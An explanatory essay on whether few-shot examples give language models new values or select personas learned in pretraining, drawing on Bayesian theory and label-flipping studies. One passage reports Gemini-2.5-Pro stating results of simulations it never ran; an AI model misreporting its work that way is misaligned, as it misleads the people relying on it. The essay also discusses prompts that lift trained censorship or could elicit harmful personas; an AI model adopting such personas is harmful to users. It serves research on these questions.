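# Do in-context examples teach a model new values or locate ones it already has?

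## What it would mean for examples to teach a value or to locate one

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. The examples often show a task, such as translating from French. They can also show a character, and the model then tends to answer as that character would. The examples may have given the model a value it lacked, or they may only have picked out a character it could already imitate.

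In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor political topics. The prompt opened with sixteen questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, each followed by an honest answer. For example, a question might ask what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, and the answer would be that the seeds pass through the gut. A question about a censored topic, such as Tiananmen, Falun Gong or Xinjiang, followed. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 15.3 without the examples and 76.9 with them, while Qwen3.5-397B went from 27.1 to 50.5.

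None of the sixteen answers touched on the censored subjects, so the facts must have been in the models already. The source of the honesty is less clear. The examples may have taught it, giving the model a disposition to be honest about such subjects that it lacked before. Or the model may have already learned how honest people, propagandists and advertisers write, and the examples led it to write as an honest person would. The apparent change in values may also have a cruder cause. Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the prompt with random chat replies, unrelated to truthfulness, also raised the honesty score notably. They suspect that most of the gain comes from a long conversation weakening the censorship, whatever the conversation contains.

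### Models, characters and examples

Developers pretrain a language model by running a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well which word or word-fragment comes next. The result is a base model, which continues a recipe as a recipe and a rant as a rant. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described GPT-3, the best-known base model of its day, as resembling "a superposition of authors" rather than a single author, because its predictions cover all the ways any person might have continued the prompt.

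A persona is a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits that a model can imitate. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and gives it a default persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) defines the default persona as the helpful assistant that appears when nobody has given behavioural instructions. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), post-training elicits and refines one of the many characters the model learned in pretraining.

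A demonstration is one worked example in a prompt, usually an input together with the response to imitate. In *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) give the pair "Happy New Year" and "Bonne année", followed by a request to translate "Thank you" into French. Prompts with a few demonstrations are called "few-shot", and prompts with none are called "zero-shot".

The weights stay frozen while the model processes a prompt, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and most models have no long-term memory that they can edit. Examples in the prompt act through activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes as it processes the prompt, so their effect ends when the prompt is removed. Since nothing is stored permanently, "teaching" has to mean that the examples supplied the content of the new behaviour, and "locating" that the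 weights supplied it.

### What counts as having a value

A value here means a stable tendency to judge and act in a certain way across many situations, including ones that no example covered. This definition draws on philosophical accounts of character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes a person who is truthful with friends but regularly deceives her family and teachers, and whom we would hardly call honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* adds that an honest person does far more than make honest statements. She also prefers honest colleagues, brings up her children to be honest, and disapproves when other people cheat. Similarly, a model that valued honesty would answer factual questions truthfully, correct its own earlier mistake, be reluctant to draft a misleading advertisement, and judge a stranger's fraud to be wrong.

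This separates a value from a skill, which is something a model can do. A value governs how the model uses its skills. The censored models occasionally gave correct answers to questions they usually answered falsely, so they had the knowledge. A value is also more than a single answer, since one true sentence about watermelon seeds could come from an honest speaker, someone copying a text, or a swindler with no reason to lie on that subject.

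The word "stable" is awkward to apply to a language model, though. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews evidence that assigning a model a persona reliably shifts the values it expresses. If a line of instructions can swap one set of values for another, the model as a whole seems to have either no settled values or too many. The workable option is to attribute values to the model under a particular prompt, and to test whether the tendency holds up in new situations while that prompt stays in place. This standard is weaker than the one we apply to people, since we expect an honest person to stay honest after reading a novel about a con man.

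This definition also leaves open whether the model has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an ongoing dispute over this. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, while representationalists also look for internal states that play the right role. A value defined as a tendency requires only the behaviour, but evidence about the model's internals still helps distinguish a changed disposition from a performance.

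### GPT-3 and the first version of the question

Researchers first asked whether examples teach a model new tasks or locate ones it already knows. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and found that it did many tasks better with a few dozen demonstrations in the prompt than with none. Despite the word "learners" in the title, they explained in a footnote that their terms were neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. In discussing the paper's limitations, they described a spectrum that runs from meeting demonstrations just like ones in the training text, to recognising a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to adapting to a particular style of a general task, to learning an entirely new skill. They guessed that GPT-3 learned to unscramble words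 or use invented ones on the spot, whereas it must have learned translation in pretraining. They added that it isn't clear what humans learn from scratch either.

Reynolds and McDonell argued more firmly that few-shot examples mainly locate a task among those the model has already learned. They used translation as an example. Ten sentence pairs can't contain the vocabulary and grammar of French, so the model must be drawing on what it has already learned, and the pairs only indicate that the task is translation. If so, another way of indicating the task should work just as well.

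On the larger of two GPT-3 models, OpenAI's prompt format had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, of 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler prompt, with just the names of the two languages and colons, scored 33.3 without examples. Adding ten examples raised that only to 33.4, and adding just one lowered it to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the lone example as part of a continuing story. On the smaller model, however, the simpler prompt scored 23.5 without examples, slightly below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format reached with ten.

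This is good evidence about translation, the only task they measured in detail. But Brown and colleagues had already placed translation among the tasks learned in pretraining, so showing that it doesn't need examples is weak evidence about tasks that no training text contains.

The same paper suggests that, instead of describing or demonstrating the criteria for a good answer to a moral question, a user could ask the model how Mahatma Gandhi, the novelist Ayn Rand or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would answer it. Each name evokes an outlook that might take paragraphs to describe, which is only possible if that outlook is already in the weights. On the locating view, a set of demonstrations also picks out something already in the weights, but less directly than a name does. Ordinary honesty probably sits near translation on the spectrum, since text is full of honest speakers, but a recently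 invented value might not.

### Three theories of what examples do

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the Bayesian account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. It treats examples as evidence about a latent concept, a hidden variable such as the task or the kind of speaker that explains why a text reads as it does. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) apply this account to personas in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their version, pretraining supplies the concepts and the prompt shifts the model's belief among them.

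According to the gradient-descent account, reading examples affects a model much as a few steps of training on them would, although its weights don't change. This seems more compatible with examples teaching a new value, but Zhou and colleagues report several objections, including a finding that the resemblance to real training is weak.

According to the vector account, a model condenses its examples into one pattern of activation, a task vector, that can make it do the task even after the examples are removed. Anthropic's *persona vectors* research describes similar patterns that control character traits, which suggests that examples might set a model's character in the same way.

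These accounts needn't exclude one another. A vector could be the form in which a model keeps the result of a Bayesian inference.

### Four tests

We can ask four questions about any experiment on examples and values. They don't all concern the same issue, and only one could settle on its own whether examples teach a model new values or locate ones it already has.

If a model picks up from its prompt a value that no pretraining text expressed, locating is ruled out. Showing that a value was absent from pretraining is the decisive test and the hardest to run. When Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for overlap with Winograd, a set of pronoun puzzles, they found 132 of the puzzles there in a different format. A similar search for a value would be harder because a value has no fixed wording. A value may also be absent as a whole while its parts are present, and a model that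 combines those parts has done something between locating and learning.

One way around the difficulty is to build the training data from scratch. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) did this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, training small models on equations attributed to invented agents. Each of the four operators had a true and a false meaning, and the agents differed in how often they used the true one. The training data showed one agent using only three of the operators, and it was truthful on those. If the data also contained agents who were truthful on all four, the model predicted that this agent would be truthful on the fourth. If the other agents were each truthful on only two operators, in differing combinations, the model predicted that it would be untruthful on the fourth, because the agent most similar to it was untruthful on that operator. The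 fourth operator's true meaning was in both datasets, but only the first contained a generally truthful character to which the model could assign the agent. The agent's label stood in for a prompt full of examples, so this is only an analogy for in-context learning, but the locating view predicts this pattern.

The scrambling test keeps all the questions and answers in the examples but matches them up at random. If the behaviour survives, the model can't have been learning from the pairing, so the examples must have worked as a cue (the literature calls this task recognition, as opposed to task learning). If the behaviour disappears, the result fits both teaching and locating, because scrambling also removes the evidence that an honest person was speaking. For example, "The seeds pass through the gut" is honest as a reply about watermelons but gibberish as a reply about the Moon.

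To tell a value from a habit of giving certain answers, we can test whether the behaviour spreads to situations that no example covered. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automatic judge. Training on false answers cut it to 10%. Putting twenty examples in the prompt, with no training, also raised truthfulness substantially, although ten did not. They argue that no facts carry over from one question to another, so a truthful persona must explain the effect. But "No" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, and a model could learn that pattern without any regard for truth. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well inside the margin of error.

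A value taught by examples would spread too, so spread alone doesn't favour either reading. The number of examples matters more. Sixteen answers hold very little information about what an honest speaker would do in every other situation, so if the model still gets those situations right, most of the content must have come from the weights, as with the French vocabulary.

The depth test is whether the change reaches the model's internal states or only its words. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a question would be truthful. It used only the activations on the question, before Alpaca had written any answer. The probe did better than chance but not well, peaking at about 65% on a standard accuracy measure (F1), and it may have been detecting the style of the question. They also found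 that their arithmetic models encoded both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of agent was supposed to be speaking. Those models seem to have computed both answers and then picked the one that suited the agent. If larger models do the same, a prompt could switch a model from false answers to true ones by changing only which answer it picks.

### Why the answer matters for alignment

If examples only locate values, prompting can elicit only what the model learned in pretraining. Where those values are good, a developer who wants decent behaviour from a base model might need only a handful of well-chosen dialogues. But the training text also contains manipulators and fanatics, and an equally short prompt could elicit their values. Some of what people want from AI systems may hardly be in the text. For example, human writing has few believable accounts of how a machine should act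 when its overseers can no longer check its work. Developers would then fix such a gap in the training data, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive AI archetypes to it.

If in-context examples can teach a model new values, developers could write examples of a value that no one had expressed before and have the model act on it the same day. But they could no longer rely on filtering the training data to keep a model from acting on a harmful value, since any user could teach it that value in a prompt.

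## The Bayesian account, in which examples are evidence about the speaker

Ten sentence pairs can show a model that the task is French translation, but they contain too little French to teach it the language. Xie and colleagues argue that a model can infer the task from the pairs because predicting ordinary text already requires this kind of inference. In their example, a prompt has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "brilliant" would also be true. Pretraining text contains many short biographies that go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts such text better if it infers that the text is a biography. The same kind of inference leads it to continue the prompt with a nationality.

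### A formula for continuing a text

In this theory, every pretraining document comes about in two steps. Chance picks a latent concept c from a prior p(c), and the concept then generates the words. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a device that moves at random among hidden states and emits a word from each. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves, and the language model sees only the words. Suppose the model has learned the overall distribution of documents perfectly. Its prediction of a continuation y after a prompt x must then be

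p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c | x) dc

Here p(c | x) is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt, and p(y | c) is the probability of the continuation if that concept is the right one. (Strictly, this second term also depends on the prompt, because y continues the text in x.) The prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(x | c) p(c), so a concept gets more weight if it makes the prompt more probable and if it was more common to begin with. Once the examples have pushed nearly all of the posterior onto one concept, the prediction is nearly the same as it would be under that concept alone. The model can do this without being trained specifically to learn from examples.

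### An honest persona with a prior of 1%

This account applies to values if the concept is the kind of person speaking. Suppose that an honest persona has a prior of 1%, a careless persona has the other 99%, and the honest persona is three times as likely as the careless one to give each example answer in the prompt. The odds on the honest persona start at 1 to 99 and triple with every example. They are 81 to 99 after four examples and 243 to 99 after five, so the fifth example makes the honest persona more probable than the careless one.

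| Examples in the prompt | Posterior, prior of 1% | Posterior, prior of one in a million | Posterior, prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.008% | 0 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 12 | 99.98% | 35% | 0 |
| 13 | 99.99% | 61% | 0 |

A much rarer persona needs only a few more examples. Making the persona ten thousand times rarer raises the number needed from five to thirteen, because each tenfold cut in the prior adds about two. The posterior follows an S-shaped curve as examples are added, and researchers have since looked for this curve in models shown dark personality traits. If the prior is zero, tripling it still gives zero, so no number of examples is enough.

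The factor of three matters more than the prior. If each answer were only 1.1 times as likely under the honest persona, it would take 49 examples to pass even odds from a prior of 1%. If the answers were equally likely under both personas, the odds would never move. For example, an honest person and a swindler would both answer truthfully about watermelon seeds, so even a thousand such answers wouldn't distinguish them. A real model has presumably learned many more than two personas, and several of them will fit any short list of true statements.

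### When the right concept wins

The arithmetic above treats the prompt as a normal sample of a persona's writing, but real prompts don't read like normal writing. In a biography, "German" leads to "physicist", but in the prompt it leads to "Mahatma Gandhi", which would be very improbable in a biography. The usual theorems that Bayesian inference converges on the truth assume that the observations are independent or come from the distribution the model expects, and neither is true here. A jump between examples might even count as evidence for the wrong concept. For example, a model might assign the jump from Einstein to Gandhi a higher probability in an almanac than in a biography.

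Xie and colleagues handle this by comparing each rival concept c with the true one, c*, through the average evidence per example:

rₙ(c) = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | c) / p(prompt | c*) ]

After n examples, the likelihood of the prompt under c is exp(n · rₙ(c)) times its likelihood under c*. If rₙ(c) settles at some negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially and only the true concept is left. The proof splits the evidence into what lies inside the examples, which favours the true concept on average, and what lies at the joins between them, which may not. The true concept is "distinguishable" if, for every rival,

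Σⱼ KLⱼ(c* ‖ c) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two concepts' predictions over the words of one example. This divergence measures how fast evidence builds up against c when c* is producing the words. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the inequality holds for every rival concept, the model's top prediction becomes the most probable answer under the true concept as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they add evidence while the bound on misleading evidence stays fixed. Both the wording of the questions and the answers contribute evidence.

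If a rival concept is too similar to the true one to rule out, its predictions must be close to the true concept's. Xie and colleagues show that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the length of an example. This is reassuring for nationalities but much less so for values, because the guarantee assumes that the test question comes from the same source as the examples. The honest person and the swindler say nearly the same things about watermelon seeds, so a model can use either one to predict answers to more questions about seeds. Their answers differ only when someone asks about the used car the swindler is selling.

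### What happened with concepts missing from pretraining

Xie and colleagues also built an artificial dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), whose concepts they controlled completely. Five equally common hidden Markov models generated 1,000 documents, about ten million words in total, from vocabularies of 50, 100 or 150 meaningless symbols. The researchers trained small networks on these documents and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 50 symbols and 64 examples of the greatest length, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) was right 60% of the time and a sixteen-layer one 85%. LSTMs, an older kind of network whose structure resembles a hidden Markov model, reached 96%.

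They then changed the pretraining data. When the documents came from only one concept, extra examples in the prompt made no difference, since there was nothing to infer. Documents with random transitions, which covered every possible pair of symbols, didn't produce in-context learning either. So the text had to fall into distinct kinds, not just be varied.

The most important test for the question of new values used prompts from five randomly generated concepts absent from pretraining, and in-context learning failed. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the view that examples locate what a model already has, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained.

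But a human value is very different from a table of random transitions. An unseen random table shares nothing useful with the five in the training data, whereas a newly invented value would be made of familiar ideas such as harm, promises and fairness. Five concepts is also very few, and how broad a prior a model acquires from more varied training is an issue for the gradient-descent account. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might reach some unseen concepts if it learned content separately from operations such as copying and reordering, because it could then apply a familiar operation to content with which that operation had never appeared.

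### The nearest available character

Their theorem assumes that the demonstrated concept is among those the model knows. Statisticians call the situation misspecified when it isn't. If the examples really come from a distribution q outside the support, the weight on each available concept after n examples is roughly proportional to

p(c) · exp(−n · KL(q ‖ c))

With enough examples, the posterior concentrates on the concept with the smallest divergence from q, even if that concept is a poor match. Further examples increase the probability assigned to the concept without making it any more accurate.

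Suppose somebody wants a model to hold that promises to the dead bind more tightly than promises to the living. Their examples feature a woman who refuses to sell the orchard her late father asked her to keep, and a man who won't publish his grandmother's recipe. If pretraining contained no one with this view, the nearest character is probably somebody devoted to family and tradition, who gives the same answers for different reasons. Now take a shopkeeper who promised a dying business rival to leave the rival's name on the sign, and who has since promised his living daughter to put hers there. The demonstrated value keeps the sign as it is, and the family loyalist repaints it. Ten thousand more orchards wouldn't correct this, because the loyalist gets the orchards right. (Some ghost story may well contain a person with exactly this view.)

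Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found this pattern with mathematical functions. They trained separate copies of GPT-2's architecture on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then gave each copy examples from a family it hadn't been trained on. With enough examples, each copy's error approached that of the best fit within its own family. A copy trained on linear functions responded to a curve with roughly the best-fitting linear function. A model trained on all three families did about as well as whichever single-family copy suited the examples best. In their analysis of a simplified case, a familiar task gets more weight when it has a low error on the examples and when their inputs resemble the ones it had in pretraining. For personas, the second factor would mean that a prompt full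 of medical questions makes the model more likely to adopt the sort of character people ask about medicine, whatever the answers are like.

Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, behaved similarly. The examples showed tasks such as giving antonyms, but with each answer spelled backwards, so the correct response to "hot" was "dloc". The model more often reversed the input word and produced "toh". Spelling a word backwards is rarer than giving an antonym but more common than doing both, and the model did only the part it had already learned. In another test, a random mathematical rule assigned words to ten labels, and Llama-3-8B scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. A GPT-2 trained on that task learned it, so the task wasn't impossible. The test was harsh, though, because no human could have stated the rule in words.

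There is also evidence that a model can go beyond its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) analysed regression tasks, each defined by a list of coefficients. Models trained on tasks from several separate subspaces (flat slices of the space of possible tasks) could also handle tasks lying between them, which had zero probability in the training data. Models trained on one subspace could not generalize this way. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) leaves open the related possibility that induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, also work on patterns that had zero probability in training.

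These results suggest that a task's frequency in the training data is a poor guide to the trained network's prior. They are still consistent with the rule that no evidence can raise a prior of zero. A finite network has to compress its training data, and the result may give some probability to mixtures that nobody wrote. The family loyalist and the stickler for contracts are both common in fiction, and a model might be able to arrive at a speaker somewhere between them.

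### Scoring a continuation by its possible speakers

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, give a version of the formula that applies to whole replies. Let U(y) be any score for a continuation, such as how truthful it is, and let μ(c; x) be the average score of the continuations that concept c would write after prompt x. The expected score of the model's reply is then

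J(x) = ∫ μ(c; x) p(c | x) dc

which is again an average over latent concepts, weighted by the posterior. In the persona example, suppose the honest persona would score 0.95 for truthfulness and the careless one 0.20. With no examples the expected score is about 0.21. With five examples it is 0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.20, or about 0.73. The model hasn't become a 73% honest character. In roughly seven conversations out of ten it continues as the honest persona, and in the others as the careless one.

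An average can't exceed its largest term, so no prompt can produce a higher expected score than the best available concept would get after that prompt. How much this limits prompting depends on what counts as a concept. For Baker and colleagues, a latent concept is any rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word. Such a rule could describe a character who learns from the text, like a law student who extracts a principle from a few cases and applies it to the next. If pretraining supplied a concept like that, examples could raise its weight, and the model could then act on a value that no one had ever written down. The reweighting claim would still be true, but much weaker. Whether it rules anything out depends on how well the model's characters can learn, which we can't determine from the formula alone.

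Real models can at best approximate this factorisation, which is exact only for an ideal transformer with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited sequences from a known collection of latent tasks.

### Whether real models pass a Bayesian test

One way to check the Bayesian account is to let a model continue its own prompt. After five examples, the posterior on honesty is 71%. If the next answer is frank with probability 60% under the honest persona and 20% under the careless one, a frank answer would raise the posterior to 88% and an evasive one would lower it to 55%. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 71%. A Bayesian's beliefs are always a martingale, meaning that their expected next value equals their present value. A model that writes its own further examples gets no new information from them, so on average it shouldn't become surer of anything.

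We can't see a model's beliefs directly, but we can see its predictions. When data are exchangeable, meaning the order of the items carries no information, the order must not affect a Bayesian model's predictions either. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) illustrate this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* with a drug trial that has results from 50 of its 100 patients. If the model fills in the missing results one patient at a time, its average prediction for patient 100 should match its prediction for patient 51.

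Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models on simple data. Given 50 outcomes of a biased coin, the models generated either 25 or 100 more. When they generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they strayed from that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

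This objection is hard to dispute when applied to exact Bayesian inference over exchangeable data, but it is weaker against Xie and colleagues, whose pretraining documents are ordered sequences. An ideal predictor trained on ordered documents may correctly expect word 100 to differ from word 51, so it could fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. Long runs also give a model many chances to slip into a different kind of text, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. With a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Even networks trained to make Bayesian predictions fail the test slightly. *Position* (2025), a paper that advocates such networks, found that their uncertainty tended to shrink a little over the first few generated samples and then held steady.

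Later studies have mostly measured how far models depart from Bayesian prediction. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that reordering the examples changes a model's predictions, and measure the errors in bits, a unit for how much worse one set of predictions is than another. After 256 observations, two Qwen2.5 models came within 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction of the exact Bayesian answer, after the researchers mixed in 1% random guessing to avoid extreme penalties. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few observations. These errors are very small, but the tests used strings of digits, where the range of possible concepts is narrow and known.

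Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, traced most errors to bad priors. Every model they tested started out expecting too many heads. Telling base models the coin's bias in words hardly changed this, but showing them flips did, and even three flips helped a good deal. The models also gave less weight to older flips. In the best fit for Llama-3.1-8B, each new flip multiplied the weight of past evidence by 0.88, and for its post-trained version by 0.47. At 0.47, a prompt of any length counts for less than two flips at full weight. If personas worked the same way, the odds in the table would stop growing after a few examples. But the coin's bias changed halfway through this test, and anyone who suspects that a coin may change should discount old flips.

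In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled, and the researchers describe this violation of the martingale property as largely transient. On a test of common sense, however, the model's averaged answers over a long run were right 50% of the time, against 78% when it answered once. Starting the run with five independently sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. A model's predictions can therefore become stable but less accurate than they were at the start, and Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

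In the newest test, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the prior and the exact probabilities of every experimental result for a world of fictional proteins, then asked them to state the posterior explicitly. Without room to reason, the models' answers strayed far from the correct ones after a few experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B identified the protein as often as an ideal Bayesian would. When the problem had no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro needed to run code to get it right, and without code it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. This is good evidence that models can apply Bayes' rule as a statistician would, but it shows little about how a handful of honest answers changes the next reply, since no one in that case supplies the priors or asks for a calculation.

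Real models seem to do only rough Bayesian inference on simple data, with poor priors and too much weight on recent items. The proof that no number of examples can overcome a zero prior assumes exact Bayesian inference, so it doesn't strictly apply to them. The case that examples can't teach new values therefore depends more on the failure on unseen concepts in GINC, and on the failures that Wang and colleagues found, than on the proof.

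### The prediction for aligned behaviour

The Bayesian account predicts that prompting can only reweight the characters the model learned in pretraining, but that even a rare kind of decency should take only a few more examples to elicit than ordinary honesty. The choice of examples should matter more than their number. A prompt meant to elicit honesty should work better if it includes someone admitting an expensive mistake or telling a customer to buy from a competitor, because a swindler wouldn't give those answers.

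If pretraining lacked a value and no character the model can draw on could work it out from the examples, more examples should improve the model's answers only where the nearest available character happens to agree with that value. A developer who showed the model hundreds of examples about orchards and then tested it on orchards would see nearly perfect results, but the model would still have the shopkeeper repaint the sign.

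## Scrambled, abstract and flipped labels: recognising a task versus learning one

If examples only indicate which task to do, wrong answers in them should do little harm, as long as the task is still recognisable. A glowing film review wrongly labelled "negative" still shows that the task is to judge sentiment. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. The tasks included detecting hate speech and choosing the right ending for a sentence, and each prompt had sixteen examples. Replacing every correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. In some set-ups, even labels that were always wrong preserved more than 90% of the improvement from examples.

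Other changes hurt performance more. Swapping the example inputs for sentences from an unrelated source mostly reduced it by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text in the usual way. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, what the possible answers are and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up which label goes with which input, but that they do learn in a looser sense that includes adapting to the format.

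Random labels are evidence against careful labelling, though. Suppose a careful person labels reviews correctly 90% of the time, and eight of the sixteen labels in a prompt are right and eight wrong. Those labels would be about 3,500 times more likely if the person had tossed a coin for each one than if they had labelled carefully (0.5¹⁶ against 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸). An ideal Bayesian would keep giving correct answers only if it had started out nearly certain that people don't label reviews by tossing coins. The models may have had that prior, which would be sensible, or they may not have used the pairing of reviews with labels at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

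Random labels also had some large effects that the averages don't show. On one dataset of financial news, they lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), an early reply, found that the importance of correct labels varied with the set-up, including the model's size and the prompt's wordiness.

### Labels that are consistently wrong

Reversed labels, unlike random ones, contain a rule that a model can learn, and that rule contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models sixteen examples of each class with every label flipped, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should score below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's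 text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, which suggests that the flipped examples disrupted their use of the labels' ordinary meaning but did not get them to apply the reversed one.

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, while that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below guessing. Flan-PaLM was also better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest size. The tuning seems to have made the model better at learning new labels but more reliant on the usual meaning of familiar ones. Not all such training can have this effect, since text-davinci-002, from a family of models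 OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, readily followed the flipped labels.

Later work confirms that the pairing of inputs with labels matters but makes the role of model size less clear. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made predictions significantly worse in LLaMA and Falcon models. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models cannot flip their labels. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. Still, Bigelow and colleagues found that a model needed substantially more examples to reverse its sentiment labels than to take on a persona.

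### One prompt in three forms

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed a way to measure recognition and learning separately. A model that only recognised the task, and otherwise relied on its pretraining, would satisfy

p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model that only recognises the task makes the same prediction whether it sees the example pairs or the same inputs and labels without being shown which label goes with which input, whereas a model that learned from the pairs would predict differently without that information.

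The researchers wrote each prompt in three forms. With film reviews, they would look like this:

| Review | Gold | Random | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| I laughed the whole way through. | The sentiment is positive | The sentiment is negative | 0 |
| The plot made no sense. | The sentiment is negative | The sentiment is negative | 1 |
| A lovely, tender film. | The sentiment is positive | The sentiment is positive | 0 |
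| I walked out after an hour. | The sentiment is negative | The sentiment is positive | 1 |
| I'd happily watch it again. | The sentiment is … | The sentiment is … | … |
| *Correct answer* | *positive* | *positive* | *0* |

The gold prompt allows both recognition and learning, while the random prompt allows only recognition. The abstract prompt drops the phrase "The sentiment is" and replaces the label words with numbers, so the model can learn what "0" means only from how the examples pair inputs with labels. Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the numbers for each prompt because they found that models already associate "0" with negative.

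The researchers tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets, using up to 32 examples. The datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3, with only eight examples, scored about 10 points above chance. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with model size and the number of examples, though small models gained almost nothing from more examples. In the largest models, abstract labels gave higher accuracy than random ones once there were more than 16 examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models could match their gold-label accuracy with abstract labels, while the largest LLaMA improved but fell short.

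Model size and the number of examples explain much of the earlier result. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion weights and sixteen examples, a range in which performance comes mainly from recognising the task rather than learning it. The performance gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models.

There is also evidence that the two abilities develop separately. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) ran the random and abstract tests on copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. Every model went through periods when one ability improved while the other got worse, and in some models these periods made up more than half of pretraining. This conflict tended to be milder in larger models.

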